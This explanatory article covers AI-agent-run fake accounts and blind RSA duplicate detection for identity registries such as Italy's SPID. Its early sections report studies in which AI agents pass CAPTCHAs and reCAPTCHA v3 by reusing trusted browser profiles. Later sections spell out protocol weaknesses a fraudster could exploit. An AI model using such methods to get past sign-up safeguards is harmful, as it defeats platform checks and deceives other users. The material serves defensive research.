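# Blind RSA duplicate detection and fake accounts run by AI agents: what a private one-person-one-account registry can limit

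## Fake accounts run by AI agents and the idea of one account per person

Online platforms mostly treat each account as one person. A forum counts votes by account, and a shop averages its reviews the same way. A person or organisation, called an operator here, can open many accounts and present them as different people. Computer scientists call these Sybil accounts, and using them to gain undue influence a Sybil attack. The natural remedy is to limit each person to one account, or some small fixed number, so that an operator who wants a thousand accounts has to find many people. To enforce this limit, a platform has to find out whether two accounts belong to the same person, preferably without anyone compiling a record of what each person does online.

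### Why someone has to certify identities

The term "Sybil attack" dates from Douceur's 2002 paper *The Sybil Attack*, which considered peer-to-peer systems, networks of computers that share storage or computing work with no one in charge. Such a network guards against a bad participant by giving the same job to several participants, but this fails if they are all one machine using different names. Douceur therefore distinguished an entity, the real participant, from an identity, the lasting name under which it appears to others. A computer that communicates with others only through messages can observe identities but must infer which entities are behind them. It can rely on a trusted agency, on its own tests, or on identities it has already accepted to vouch for others. Douceur proved that without a trusted agency one party can always pose as several, except under conditions that he thought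 no large system could meet.

A computer can directly test whether two parties are distinct only by asking them to do something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same moment. A party with ρ times the resources of the weakest legitimate participant can then pass as ρ participants. If the tests happen at different moments, one party can present any number of identities by solving the puzzles one after another on the same machine. Vouching helps little, because if a newcomer needs the word of q accepted identities, q colluding parties can vouch for as many invented newcomers as they like. If |C| honest members run their tests at uncoordinated times, even a single weak party can obtain |C|/q identities, or 1,000 with 10,000 members and ten required vouchers.

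Douceur's results on direct tests apply to a social network such as Facebook, even though it has someone in charge and the systems he studied did not. A platform that takes sign-ups from strangers is in the position of his single testing computer. Applicants solve a sign-up puzzle one at a time, and in that case he found no limit on the number of fake identities one attacker can create. The agency that certifies identities can also be implicit. Douceur pointed out that a system that identifies computers by their internet address relies on the body that allocates the addresses. Requiring a phone number or credit card at sign-up works similarly because, as *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes, both rely on an earlier identity check.

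According to *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026), SybilGuard's designers conceded that an authority could easily control Sybil attacks by issuing credentials against government-issued numbers. They instead based their defence on the pattern of who knows whom, because no single body is trusted by every user worldwide and requests for sensitive information scare users away.

### What AI agents change

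Until recently, Sybil attacks needed people to write the posts and answer the messages. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) argues that this dependence on people limited both the scale and the quality of deception. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to read web pages, fill in forms and carry out multi-step tasks, weaken that limit. According to the same paper, AI-run users are becoming harder to distinguish from people and cheaper to run.

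The usual barrier at sign-up is a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs. In *Broken Gates*, Ousat, Turkmen and colleagues (2026) tested four widely used defences on live pages of their own. Two of them, hCaptcha and Google's reCAPTCHA v2, can present a puzzle. The other two, Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile, mostly check the visitor's browser and behaviour in the background. The researchers used seven commercial solving services, which take a challenge and return a token certifying that someone or something has solved it. Each service made 100 attempts on each page it supported.

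All seven services passed reCAPTCHA v2 every time, and the six that support Turnstile passed that every time too. Only two services support hCaptcha, and one of them passed its harder version only 58% of the time. Prices ranged from $0.10 to $5.00 per thousand solutions, so the puzzle adds at most half a cent to the cost of an account. reCAPTCHA v3 was much harder to pass. The services averaged a 23% success rate, and three of them never passed.

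An AI agent can get around that last obstacle in a different way, because it controls the browser that the defence evaluates. reCAPTCHA v3 gives each visit a score between 0 and 1, and by default a site admits scores above 0.5. When Ousat and colleagues ran four agents in a fresh browser, or in one signed in to a newly created Google account, the agents scored 0.1 and failed all 20 attempts. In a browser with a long-used Google account, the same agents got through in 18 to 20 of 20 attempts, and the few failures came from agents that did not finish the form. The trusted browser profile worked for every agent and could be reused repeatedly. Off-the-shelf agents generally did less well. Manus never got past any defence, and Perplexity's Comet declined to fill in the login forms.

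The tests used login pages, and a few hundred attempts are too few to show how long one profile would keep its good standing under thousands of sign-ups. The result still matters for any rule of one account per person, because the best of the four defences responded mostly to an account's history, which an operator can share among any number of agents.

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) reports results somewhat more favorable to defenders. The researchers tested eight multimodal models as agents on ten families of interactive puzzles in a simulated browser. On clean pages, Claude Opus 4.6 did best, solving 90%, followed by Gemini 3.1 Pro at 74% and GPT-5.4 at 70%. The weakest model solved 9%. The researchers then also required the record of clicks and drags to fit a genuine solving process. On the eight families that allow this check, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 88% to 24%, and Gemini 3.1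 Pro had the best result at 45%.

The lower numbers are not very reassuring, because newer models have replaced the early 2026 ones tested and an operator does not need a high success rate. If a site permits retries, a 45% success rate means a little over two attempts per account on average. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs*, a 2026 paper, proposes 27 new puzzle formats aimed at the remaining gaps between people and models, and describes existing formats as "speed bumps" for agents. Better puzzles may well delay agents, but they would not stop a hired person from solving one after another for the same operator, which is Douceur's point about tests given at different times.

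An operator has to keep fake accounts active after opening them. Maleki, Sainz and Legarda (2026), in *Human Challenge Oracle*, observe that puzzles and one-time personhood checks apply when an account is created, after which automation can keep many accounts active at little recurring cost. They propose requiring every account to pass a short timed challenge in each period. If one person can pass at most τ challenges per period, an operator with m people can keep at most m × τ accounts active. With hourly challenges, ten people who can each pass 20 an hour could sustain 200 accounts. The bound holds only if machines fail the challenges under time pressure, which Maleki and colleagues state as an assumption. That assumption is shaky because agents have improved quickly at solving puzzles.

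### What a large platform reports

Meta's published figures on fake accounts measure different things. Meta (2026) told a UK parliamentary committee that it acted against about 1.1 billion fake accounts on Facebook in the last quarter of 2025. The quarterly count has recently ranged from 687 million to 1.4 billion. Meta says its automated systems found 99.9% of these accounts before any user reported them, but that percentage excludes fake accounts that nobody found. In its report under the EU's disinformation code, Meta (2026) estimated that fake accounts still in use made up about 4% of Facebook's worldwide daily active people in the third quarter of 2025 and 5% in the fourth.

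Duplicate accounts are a separate problem, because a person's second account may not be fake in any other way. There is little public data on them. The latest figures, which Porcelli cites, are from Meta's annual report for 2023, when about 10% of monthly active users were duplicate accounts and about 4% were false ones. According to PPC Land's *Facebook banned 3.5 billion fake accounts in 2025, VAB analysis finds*, the advertising body VAB says Meta has not published these numbers in its securities filings since then.

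Meta's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly filing that covers all its main apps, helps explain why the number is hard to produce. Meta does not require people to use a common identifier, so it estimates which accounts belong to the same person from signals such as devices, internet addresses and user names. It estimates the error in its count of people at roughly 3% and warns that the true error could be larger. Meta also estimates that under 5% of daily active people consisted solely of accounts that break the rules, including bots and spam accounts. That estimate leaves out someone with fifty such accounts and one legitimate account if Meta has matched the accounts to one person.

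None of these figures isolates accounts run by AI agents, but Meta does report AI use by particular operators. Its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describe a Pakistani network that relied on AI to pick targets, write in several languages and generate realistic video. This was one of six covert influence networks that Meta removed in the first half of 2026. Together they had about 1,450 Facebook accounts, an average of roughly 240 each. Under a strict limit of one account per person, a network of average size would need about 240 enrolled people.

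### Four questions about an account

Discussions of fake accounts often run together four questions:

1. Is this a human?
2. Has this human already enrolled?
3. Who controls the account now?
4. What is the account doing?

Different tools address them. CAPTCHAs are meant to tell humans from programs. For the rest, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists three separate controls. The first, for enrolment, is a root credential limited to one per human. The second ties each AI agent to its principal, the person or organisation it acts for, so that others can see when several agents belong to the same principal. The third, for conduct, is statistical detection of suspicious clusters of accounts.

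Three invented cases show how much the answers can differ. Ben owns a restaurant and enrols twice, through two different organisations, to praise it under two names. Anna enrols once, truthfully, and then lets an agent run her account, perhaps innocently. A marketing firm pays 200 people to enrol once each and hand over their accounts. All of these people are human, and only Ben would fail a duplicate check, although software runs Anna's account and the firm controls 200 others.

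A duplicate check tests only whether a person has already enrolled. It compares identifiers, and an invented identifier matches nothing, so the check's value depends on earlier checks that the person exists. It also does not control what an account publishes. Porcelli concedes the same about his own scheme for limiting identities on the web, where a person may vouch for a page that a machine wrote.

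### Identity providers and the lists they cannot simply merge

People's identities have to be checked before duplicates can be detected. An identity provider checks who a person is and issues a digital identity that other services accept. At enrolment, the provider examines a document, in person or remotely, and records a personal identifier, which is a number or code meant to be unique to one person, such as the Italian tax code. When the person later logs in to another service, the provider confirms the login, so the service does not have to inspect the document itself.

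The confirmation does not have to reveal who the person is. *BISON* (2024) describes a login protocol in which the provider authenticates the user and signs a disguised value. Each service uses the signed value to obtain its own pseudonym for that user. Two services cannot tell by comparing pseudonyms whether they have the same user, and the provider does not learn which service the user is visiting.

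This protects people from being tracked, but it leaves a gap when there is more than one issuer. Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which a state could, for instance, offer to every holder of a tax number. Each issuer gives an eligible person at most one credential, but this limit doesn't cover credentials from other issuers. In Porcelli's formula, if issuer i allows a person kᵢ identities on a site in a given period, and the site accepts several issuers, the person can appear there as up to Σkᵢ different visitors. With five issuers that each allow one, Ben can have five accounts without breaking any issuer's rule. To limit him to one account, the issuers have to discover that they have enrolled the same person.

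Digital identity providers could look for duplicates by merging their customer lists and searching for repeated identifiers, but European data-protection law restricts this. The General Data Protection Regulation limits an organisation's use of personal data to what is necessary for the purposes for which it collected the data. It also lets member states set extra conditions on the use of national identification numbers. Preventing fraud is a legitimate interest under the regulation, so some form of checking may well be lawful, but a full copy of every list is much harder to justify when a narrower method would do. The merged list would show each provider its competitors' customers, and a thief who copied it would learn where everyone on it holds a digital identity. Replacing each identifier with an ordinary hash, a fixed scrambled code, gives little protection. An Italian tax code is derived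 from a person's name, sex, and date and place of birth, so anyone who knows these can compute the code, hash it and look for a match.

The providers need a way to learn that two enrolments concern the same person without revealing the identifier to each other or to any central service that helps them. One published protocol does this with blind RSA evaluation, in which a server applies its secret key to a disguised input without seeing the input itself. Its designers developed it in 2025 and 2026 to counter identity theft in SPID, the Italian public digital identity system, not to counter AI agents or Sybil accounts. *The Postman* (Costa, 2025) describes how Poste Italiane and other providers implement SPID to a common specification.

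Using it for that purpose is an extension that needs testing, because the people behind a set of Sybil accounts may have agreed to take part, and may have been paid. If so, each of them can enrol once under their own name, and there is no duplicate to find. In identity theft, by contrast, a criminal enrols under the name of someone who has not agreed and would want to know about it.

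## How blind RSA evaluation works

In blind RSA evaluation, an identity provider that holds a personal identifier and a central service that holds a secret key jointly compute a code. The code is always the same for one person, and no provider can compute it alone. *A Privacy-Preserving Information-Sharing Protocol for Federated Authentication* (Buccafurri and Licciardi, 2025) uses this exchange to check for duplicates. *A Privacy-Preserving Protocol to Prevent Fraudulent SPID Registrations* (Buccafurri, Licciardi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formulas with the Italian tax code as the personal identifier.

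Cryptographers call this kind of joint computation an oblivious pseudorandom function, or OPRF. Davidson, Faz-Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Oblivious Pseudorandom Functions (OPRFs) Using Prime-Order Groups*, define it as a protocol in which one party supplies an input and the other a key. The first party gets the output but learns nothing about the key, and the key holder learns neither the input nor the output. "Pseudorandom" means that nobody without the key can tell the outputs from random values. Plain RSA does not quite meet this requirement, which matters for tax codes.

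### Blinding, evaluation and unblinding

The owner of an RSA key multiplies two large prime numbers to get the modulus N. The owner publishes N and an exponent e, and keeps a second exponent d secret. All calculations keep only the remainder after division by N, written "mod N". Raising a number to the power e and then to the power d, or the reverse, gives back the original number. Anyone who could factor N into its two primes could work out d, so RSA is secure only as long as factoring N is impractical.

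Let x be the personal identifier and H a hash function that turns it into a number below N. The exchange has three steps:

1. The identity provider picks a random number r, computes X = H(x)·rᵉ mod N, and sends X to the central service.
2. The central service computes Y = Xᵈ mod N and returns Y.
3. The provider multiplies Y by r⁻¹, the number that gives 1 when multiplied by r mod N. The result is Y·r⁻¹ = H(x)ᵈ mod N.

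The blinding can be removed because raising a product to the power d raises each factor to that power. Xᵈ therefore equals H(x)ᵈ·rᵉᵈ, and rᵉᵈ equals r because raising a number to the power e and then d returns the original number.

For example, a toy key could use the primes 5 and 11, so that N = 55, with exponents e = 3 and d = 27. These exponents match because 3 × 27 = 81 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (5 − 1)(11 − 1) = 40. If the identifier hashes to 2 and the provider picks r = 7, the provider computes 7³ mod 55 = 13 and sends 2 × 13 = 26. The central service returns 26²⁷ mod 55 = 16. The inverse of 7 is 8, because 7 × 8 mod 55 = 1, so the provider computes 16 × 8 mod 55 = 18. This equals 2²⁷ mod 55, although the central service never received the 2.

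The table sets this exchange beside two others under the same key.

| Hashed identifier | r | Sent to the central service | Returned | Result after unblinding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 | 26 | 16 | 18 |
| 2 | 6 | 47 | 53 | 18 |
| 3 | 3 | 26 | 16 | 42 |

Two different identifiers can lead to the same messages, 26 and 16. Leaving out numbers that share a factor with N, which are extremely rare at real key sizes, every possible hash has exactly one r that turns it into 26. Because the provider picks r at random, all the hashes remain equally likely, and no amount of computing power would help the central service choose between them. It also can't tell from the messages alone that 26 and 47 stood for the same person.

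Without the hash, a provider could multiply results it already had to get codes it never requested. For example, the results for 2 and 3 are 18 and 42. Their product, 756, leaves a remainder of 41 when divided by N, and 41 is the result for 6. Hashing the identifier first makes this impractical if H spreads its outputs over the full range up to N, because identifiers whose hashes are related in this way are then too hard to find.

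The secrecy argument also assumes a properly made key. Denis, Jacobs and Wood (2023), in *RSA Blind Signatures*, note that a malicious server can publish an invalid public key and use it to learn about guessable inputs. Suppose the toy service published e = 5 instead of 3. The fifth powers mod 55 take only 8 different values, where the cubes take 40, so the service could rule out 32 of the 40 possible hashes from a single disguised message. No secret exponent matches e = 5, so the final result would fail the provider's check, but the provider would already have sent the message. One defence is for the server to prove that it generated the key honestly. Buccafurri and Licciardi's protocol has no such proof. In the SPID version, Buccafurri and colleagues assume that the central service and the providers follow the protocol, though they may try to infer what they can from it. Their security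 analysis is an informal sketch under that assumption.

### Why the result has to repeat

The result H(x)ᵈ contains no trace of r. If Ben the restaurant owner enrols twice with the same tax code, the calculation gives the same number both times, however the providers disguised it. A registry can therefore find the duplicate by looking for a match. (In the full protocol each provider also applies a secret exponent of its own, so that one person has a different code at each provider.)

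Blind RSA evaluation uses the arithmetic of the blind signature, which David Chaum introduced in the early 1980s for untraceable digital cash. A blind signature lets someone sign a message without seeing it. In Chaum's scheme, a customer makes up a random serial number and disguises it, and the bank signs the disguised number and charges the customer's account. Once the customer removes the disguise, any shop can verify the bank's signature, but the bank cannot tell which customer the signed number came from. Privacy Pass, a more recent system, uses similar methods to give visitors who pass a website's check a supply of anonymous tokens for later visits.

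Each coin or token must be unique, because a repeat is a sign that somebody has spent it twice. Two tokens issued to Ben share nothing that would link them to him. They can prove that their holder passed a check, but not that the same person passed it at two providers. Duplicate detection needs the same blinding, but with a fixed input instead of a random one.

That change creates a risk. RFC 9474, by Denis and colleagues, is the main modern reference for blind RSA signatures. It defines four variants, and the two recommended ones put 32 fresh random bytes in front of every message, so signing the same message twice gives unrelated results. Only one variant always produces the same signature for the same message. RFC 9474 restricts it to messages with high entropy, meaning that the possible values are too numerous and too evenly likely for anyone to guess, and a tax code does not meet that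 condition. Adding random bytes would remove the risk, but it would also stop the results from matching.

RFC 9474 also forbids using a signing key in any other protocol. Buccafurri and Licciardi mention only one key pair for the central service, which both evaluates disguised identifiers and signs tokens confirming that someone has enrolled. If the service used d for both jobs, a provider could make up a token, disguise its contents, submit them as though they were an identifier, and unblind the answer into a valid signature. Using a separate key to sign tokens prevents this.

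### Guessable identifiers

The raw result H(x)ᵈ protects the identifier no better than an ordinary hash does, because anyone who has it can recover H(x) by raising it to the public exponent e. In the toy example, 18³ = 5,832, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by the modulus, and 2 is the hash of the identifier. The attacker can then hash candidate tax codes until one gives 2.

This is quick for real tax codes. Suppose the attacker knows only the name and sex of someone born in Italy. A century has about 36,500 birth dates and Italy has roughly 8,000 municipalities, so there are about 290 million combinations. Each takes one hash, and an ordinary computer can compute millions of hashes per second.

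This is also why plain RSA does not meet the definition of an OPRF. Anyone with the public key can distinguish H(x)ᵈ from a random number by testing it. Buccafurri and Licciardi start from a definition that applies a second hash, H′, to the RSA output. But their calculation ends at H(x)ᵈ, and they build the provider pseudonyms, the codes that stand for a person at each provider, without the second hash.

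Applying H′ helps against an outsider. Someone who steals H′(H(x)ᵈ) cannot invert the hash to recover H(x)ᵈ, and testing a guess now means computing H(guess)ᵈ, which requires d. As Denis and colleagues note, Jarecki, Kiayias and Krawczyk showed in 2014 that hashing a message together with its deterministic blind signature yields an OPRF.

A final hash alone does not hide a tax code from the central service, which has d and can compute the final code for every candidate. It also does not stop anyone allowed to query the service from testing guesses one at a time. The design therefore needs either a further secret that the central service lacks, which the providers' own exponents could supply, or a rule about who may send queries and how many. Such a rule can be effective because Anna Lysyanskaya proved for the RFC 9474 variants, under a standard type of assumption about RSA, that n queries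 cannot yield more than n valid signatures, so an attacker limited to a thousand queries can test only about a thousand guesses.

### Checking the answer

The equation that exposes a raw result also lets a provider check it, by raising the result to the power e and confirming that this gives H(x). If the toy service had returned 17 instead of 16, unblinding would have given 26, and 26³ leaves a remainder of 31, not 2. Without this check, a dishonest service could let a favoured person enrol repeatedly by giving that person's providers wrong answers, which produce codes that match nothing in the registry. In RFC 9474, the server makes the same check before it replies, because a faulty calculation can leak the secret key.

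OPRFs can be built on an elliptic curve, which is a large set of points with a rule for adding them. Multiplying a point by a number means adding that many copies of it together. In RFC 9497 (Davidson et al.), the provider hashes the identifier to a point P, multiplies it by a random number r, and sends the result to the server. The server multiplies this by its secret key k, and the provider multiplies the reply by the inverse of r, which leaves k·P. The provider then hashes k·P together with the identifier to produce the output. No public exponent turns k·P back into P, so someone who steals k·P cannot test guesses against it without the key or access to the server.

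The basic version doesn't let the provider check the answer either. A verifiable version adds a short proof that the server used the key behind its published public key, without revealing that key. One proof can cover a batch of requests. For guessable identifiers, the verifiable version seems a better fit than RSA, because the public equation that lets an honest provider check an RSA answer also lets a thief test guesses.

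Curve messages are also smaller. A point takes between 32 and 67 bytes in RFC 9497, depending on the curve, and the proof adds 64 bytes on the curve with the smallest points. An RSA message is as long as the modulus, which is 256 bytes for a 2,048-bit key and 512 bytes for the 4,096-bit keys in the RFC 9474 test examples. The difference hardly matters for enrolment, which happens rarely. Ten million raw results from a 2,048-bit key would take up about 2.6 gigabytes, and hashing them would reduce that considerably.

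In the curve design, answering queries slowly weakens the key. According to Davidson and colleagues, an attacker who makes Q queries can reduce the security level by up to log₂(Q)/2 bits. About 67 million queries would take 13 bits off a 128-bit level, but the attack would still be impractical. They suggest limiting queries or changing keys. Changing the key is difficult for a registry because a person's new code would no longer match the old one. If the registry stored raw points, the service could update them by multiplying each by k′/k, where k is the old key and k′ is the new one. If it stored only hashes, the providers would have to submit every identifier again.

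### Splitting the key

With either kind of mathematics, several servers can share the secret key so that no single server can compute codes for guessed identifiers. In the toy example, one server could hold 13 and another 14, which add up to d = 27. Each server receives the disguised value 26, and they return 31 and 36 respectively. The product of these is 1,116, which leaves a remainder of 16 when divided by 55, the same answer the single service gave. Both servers have to respond in this example, but in a threshold scheme any sufficiently large subset of the servers is enough.

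*Proof-of-Uniqueness* (Vozda, Peresini and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype registry of this kind for blockchain applications that allow one account per person. Three servers jointly derive a fixed code from an identifier that an issuer has certified, and the registry rejects any code it has already recorded. Identifiers stay confidential as long as fewer than the threshold number of servers collude. This guarantee does not cover an issuer that submits its own customers' identifiers to see what codes come back. As in any such registry, duplicate detection depends on keeping the same key, because a new key would give the same identifier a different code.

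### If someone breaks RSA

A large enough quantum computer could factor N with Shor's algorithm and recover d, so RFC 9474 explicitly does not claim to be ready for quantum computers. Recent estimates of the machine required depend on the assumed hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) estimates that fewer than 100,000 physical qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, could break a 2,048-bit RSA key in about a month. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) estimates about 23,000 qubits and 3.14 days, using a special type of qubit assumed to be free of one of the two main kinds of error. On the same hardware, breaking a common 256-bit elliptic curve would take at most 30,000 qubits and one hour. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) considers a more conventional machine with half a million qubits a more likely way to break such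 curves. These estimates give no reason to prefer elliptic curves to RSA for protection against quantum computers.

RSA may be at risk even before quantum computers can break it. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that unreleased AI models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the algorithms. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the post-quantum standards of NIST, the US standards institute, were unaffected. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Matthew Prince of Cloudflare, who had been briefed, advising people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves is affected. Anyone designing a new registry now should probably plan to replace both.

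An attacker who broke the RSA key and recovered d still could not tell which identifier an old disguised message contains, because each message fits every possible identifier equally well. But the attacker could compute the registry code for every plausible tax code and look for matches in a stolen copy of the registry, and a final hash would not prevent this. The providers' exponents would add little protection in Buccafurri and Licciardi's design, since each is the secret half of an ordinary RSA key and the same attack would recover it.

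Quantum-resistant replacements exist mainly as research. NIST's post-quantum standards cover key exchange and ordinary signatures but do not include an OPRF. *Pivot* (2026) proposes a verifiable OPRF with a split key. It is based on isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves, and relies on a different mathematical problem from the one Shor's algorithm solves. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reviews recent AI-found results on lattices, the mathematics behind the main NIST standards, and recommends systems that let operators replace individual schemes quickly. A registry of this kind is hard to build that way because the k′/k conversion works only within one curve. Moving to different mathematics would require every provider to resubmit the identifier of every person it has enrolled.

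## How identity providers check for a duplicate enrolment together

A repeatable code for each person helps against duplicates only if identity providers can compare their codes. Buccafurri and Licciardi published a general procedure for this in December 2025. In 2026 they adapted it to SPID with three colleagues from Poste Italiane, the Italian postal company, which is a SPID provider. Both versions target one kind of fraud, so they stop some applicants and let others through.

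### SPID and the second identity

SPID is a single login for the online services of Italian public bodies and some private companies. Private companies accredited by AgID, the government's digital agency, issue the identities. According to AgID's *SPID*, people can apply to whichever provider they prefer. AgID's *Italian Public Digital Identity System records over one billion logins in 2022* (2023), now a few years old, reports 33.5 million identities, more than 6 million of them issued in the preceding year. Buccafurri and colleagues put SPID logins at over 1.2 billion, more than 90% of all online access to public administration.

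A SPID applicant supplies a tax code, an identity document, an email address and a mobile number. The provider can verify the applicant's identity face to face, in a video call, or electronically, for example with the chip in an identity card or the applicant's existing digital signature. Each provider does this alone. One person may hold identities from several providers, and until recently a provider could not find out whether another had already issued one for the same tax code.

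"Double SPID" fraud takes advantage of this. *SPID, una sola identità per persona* (Notarianni, 2026) describes how a criminal obtains someone's documents, gets past one provider's identity check and opens a second SPID under the victim's tax code, with a different phone number and email address. Providers must confirm that applicants control their contact details, but the details need not be registered in the applicant's name, so messages about the new identity go to the criminal. The victim's own SPID still works. The criminal can then log in to a service such as NoiPA, which handles the pay of many public employees, and change the bank account that receives the victim's salary. The fraud depends on a provider accepting the wrong person, and Notarianni points out that having two SPIDs is not a weakness in itself.

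It is unclear how often this happens. Buccafurri and colleagues write of isolated cases, though a provider has some reason to see it that way. Punto Informatico's *SPID cambia* reports that the fraud hit state employees in particular and that NoiPA had to intervene. AgID's *Esito provvedimenti adottati per situazioni rilevanti ai sensi dell’articolo 32-bis del CAD* (2026) lists proceedings against companies it supervises, including three joined cases concerning Namirial's SPID and electronic signature services, which Namirial paid €400,000 to close in 2022. The list gives little idea of how many people have had an identity stolen.

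### Italy's own check

Italy has now introduced a check that does not use the protocol, and providers had until 30 November 2026 to adapt to it. After identifying an applicant, a provider must ask the national population register, ANPR, how many valid SPID identities that person already has. According to imgpress' *Spid* (2026), the register returns only a number, which includes suspended identities but not expired or revoked ones, and the provider must tell the applicant the result. The register also notifies citizens whenever a provider activates a SPID in their name. Punto Informatico's *Cruscotto ANPR per vedere gli SPID associati al codice fiscale* adds that these notices can arrive through the state's IO app, and that citizens will be able to see all their personal SPIDs on a dashboard.

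For now, a provider may still issue a second identity when the register returns a one. A draft reform, approved by the cabinet on 25 November but not yet final, would limit each person to one personal SPID and tighten the identity checks that the fraud exploits. According to Sky TG24's *SPID e IT-Wallet, nuove regole in arrivo* (2026), providers could no longer accept a digital signature as proof of identity for a SPID with two-factor login, the most common kind, and the highest security level would require an in-person meeting. Notarianni notes that the draft does not settle what happens to people who already have two SPIDs.

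The premise of both papers, that providers cannot detect a second identity, is therefore out of date for SPID. SPID may also end before it can adopt a new protocol. AgID's *SPID* (2025) announced two-year renewals of the providers' agreements, with a possible extension of up to 36 months, to accompany a move to a single digital identity.

The protocol is still relevant where no public register can check for duplicates. ANPR can return a count because providers must give it the details of every identity they issue and keep them up to date. A state may see little harm in keeping such a list, since it already has everyone's tax code. But private issuers, or issuers in several countries, usually have no body they would all trust with the list, and a platform that wants to limit accounts worldwide has the same problem.

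### First enrolment and the provider pseudonym

As before, the central service holds the key with modulus N and exponents e and d. Each provider also has an RSA key of its own, with a secret exponent t. A person's provider pseudonym is H(x)ᵈᵗ mod N, where H(x) is the hashed tax code. The provider and the central service compute it together once the applicant has passed the identity check:

1. The provider picks a random r and computes the disguised value H(x)·rᵉ mod N.
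2. It raises this to its own exponent t, again mod N, and sends the result to the central service.
3. The central service raises what it receives to the power d and returns it.
4. The provider divides by rᵗ mod N, which leaves the pseudonym.

The only change from plain blind evaluation is the extra exponent t. Raising H(x)·rᵉ to the powers t and d gives H(x)ᵈᵗ·rᵗ, because the exponents e and d cancel, so the provider has to remove rᵗ instead of r.

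In the toy example, N = 55, e = 3 and d = 27. Let provider A have the modulus 91, the public exponent 5 and the secret exponent 29. These match because 5 × 29 = 145 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (7 − 1)(13 − 1) = 72. Suppose Anna's tax code hashes to 2 and A picks r = 4. The disguised value is 2 × 4³ = 128, which leaves 18 mod 55. A computes 18²⁹ mod 55 = 8 and sends it. The central service returns 8²⁷ mod 55 = 2. To remove the disguise, A computes 4²⁹ mod 55 = 14. Dividing by 14 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 14 × 4 = 56 leaves 1, so Anna's pseudonym at A is 2 × 4 = 8. (It equals the value A sent only because the numbers are so small.)

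If Anna enrols at A again, she gets 8 again, whatever r is. At a provider B with the secret exponent 31, her pseudonym would be 18³¹ mod 55 = 7. Only someone with the right secrets can tell that 8 and 7 stand for the same person. Cryptographers call this domain separation, and it complicates finding duplicates across providers.

Anna then needs a token to show at her next enrolment. Her device creates a key pair and sends the public key with her pseudonym to the central service. The service sends a challenge, which her device answers using the private key. If the answer is right, the service records the pseudonym 8 with the status "ok" and signs the pair of pseudonym and public key. This signed pair is the token, and someone who copies it cannot use it without the private key. Buccafurri and Licciardi call the signature blind, but the service sees and stores the pseudonym it is signing, so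 an ordinary signature would work just as well.

In the general version, the provider passes the pseudonym and public key to the central service at this point. In the SPID version, the user sends them directly, and nothing in the message shows that a provider approved the person. The service cannot match the pseudonym to its earlier exchange with A, because that exchange was disguised. As published, the SPID version would let anyone send a made-up number as the pseudonym, with a new key, and receive a valid token. Having the provider sign the pseudonym and public key would fix this.

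### A later enrolment with a token

When Anna wants a second SPID from provider B, she shows a token she already has from any provider and answers a challenge with her private key. If the token is invalid or her answer is wrong, B stops and the service records an alarm against 7, her pseudonym at B. Otherwise, B does its own identity check. If she passes, the service records pseudonym 7 with the status ok and gives her a second token.

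This is meant to separate Anna from a thief who has her documents but not her device. However, the published steps don't include a check that the token belongs to the person named on the application. Suppose the thief has a SPID from A in his own name, and his tax code hashes to 3. His pseudonym at A is 42²⁹ mod 55 = 27, so his token carries 27. He applies to B as Anna and shows his own token. The signature is genuine, and he has the private key. B can't tell that A's code for Anna is 8, not 27, because B doesn't have A's secret exponent.

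If the thief also gets past B's identity check, the service records Anna's pseudonym at B as ok and issues him a token for it. No further check runs, because he showed a valid token. This is the original form of double SPID fraud, with the one added requirement that the thief has enrolled honestly once.

B could close the gap by running the global check described below for every applicant and accepting a token only if its pseudonym is among those computed for the tax code on the application. B would then learn which provider issued the token, which the designers wanted to avoid. A zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else, could hide the provider's identity but would make the protocol more complicated.

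A valid token is also designed to let its holder enrol again, because SPID permits several identities per person. Ben the restaurant owner could get a second identity just by showing the token from his first. A registry that allows only one enrolment per person would instead have to treat the token as evidence of a duplicate.

### The global check

Newcomers have no token, and neither does a thief who has never enrolled. A provider cannot tell them apart by looking at them, so it has to run the global check on everyone who arrives without a token, including every genuine first-time applicant. The difficulty is that a duplicate can be in the registry under any provider's code. If B is asking, the check works like this:

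1. B disguises the hashed tax code as H(x)·rᵉ mod N and sends it to the central service.
2. The service forwards it to every other provider. Each raises it to its own secret exponent, mod N, and returns the result.
3. The service raises each result to the power d and sends them all to B.
4. B removes the disguise from each one, which gives the pseudonym this person would have at each provider.
5. B sends these candidates to the service, which looks for any that it has recorded as ok.

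(By sending the candidates together, B also tells the service that they all belong to one person.)

In the fourth step, B needs rᵗ mod N, where t is A's exponent, to remove the disguise from A's result. During enrolment, A could compute this alone because it knew both r and t. Now B knows r and A knows t, and neither should reveal its number to the other. Buccafurri and Licciardi therefore add an exchange that uses A's own RSA key. B picks a random k, raises it to A's public exponent and multiplies the result by r. A raises the product to its secret exponent and returns the result, which B divides by k. All of these calculations use A's own modulus.

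The exchange hides r from A but returns the wrong number. Suppose someone applies to B under Anna's tax code without a token, and B picks r = 4. B sends 18, A turns it into 8, and the service returns 2, as it did when Anna enrolled. B now needs 14. With k = 2, B sends A 2⁵ × 4 = 128, which leaves 37 mod 91. A returns 37²⁹ mod 91 = 46, and half of that is 23, not 14.

Both 23 and 14 are remainders of 4²⁹, but 23 is the remainder after dividing by 91, and B needs 14, the remainder after dividing by 55. B cannot calculate 14 from 23. Dividing 2 by 23 mod 55 gives 24 instead of 8. The registry contains no 24, so the service reports no match, and B enrols the applicant as a newcomer.

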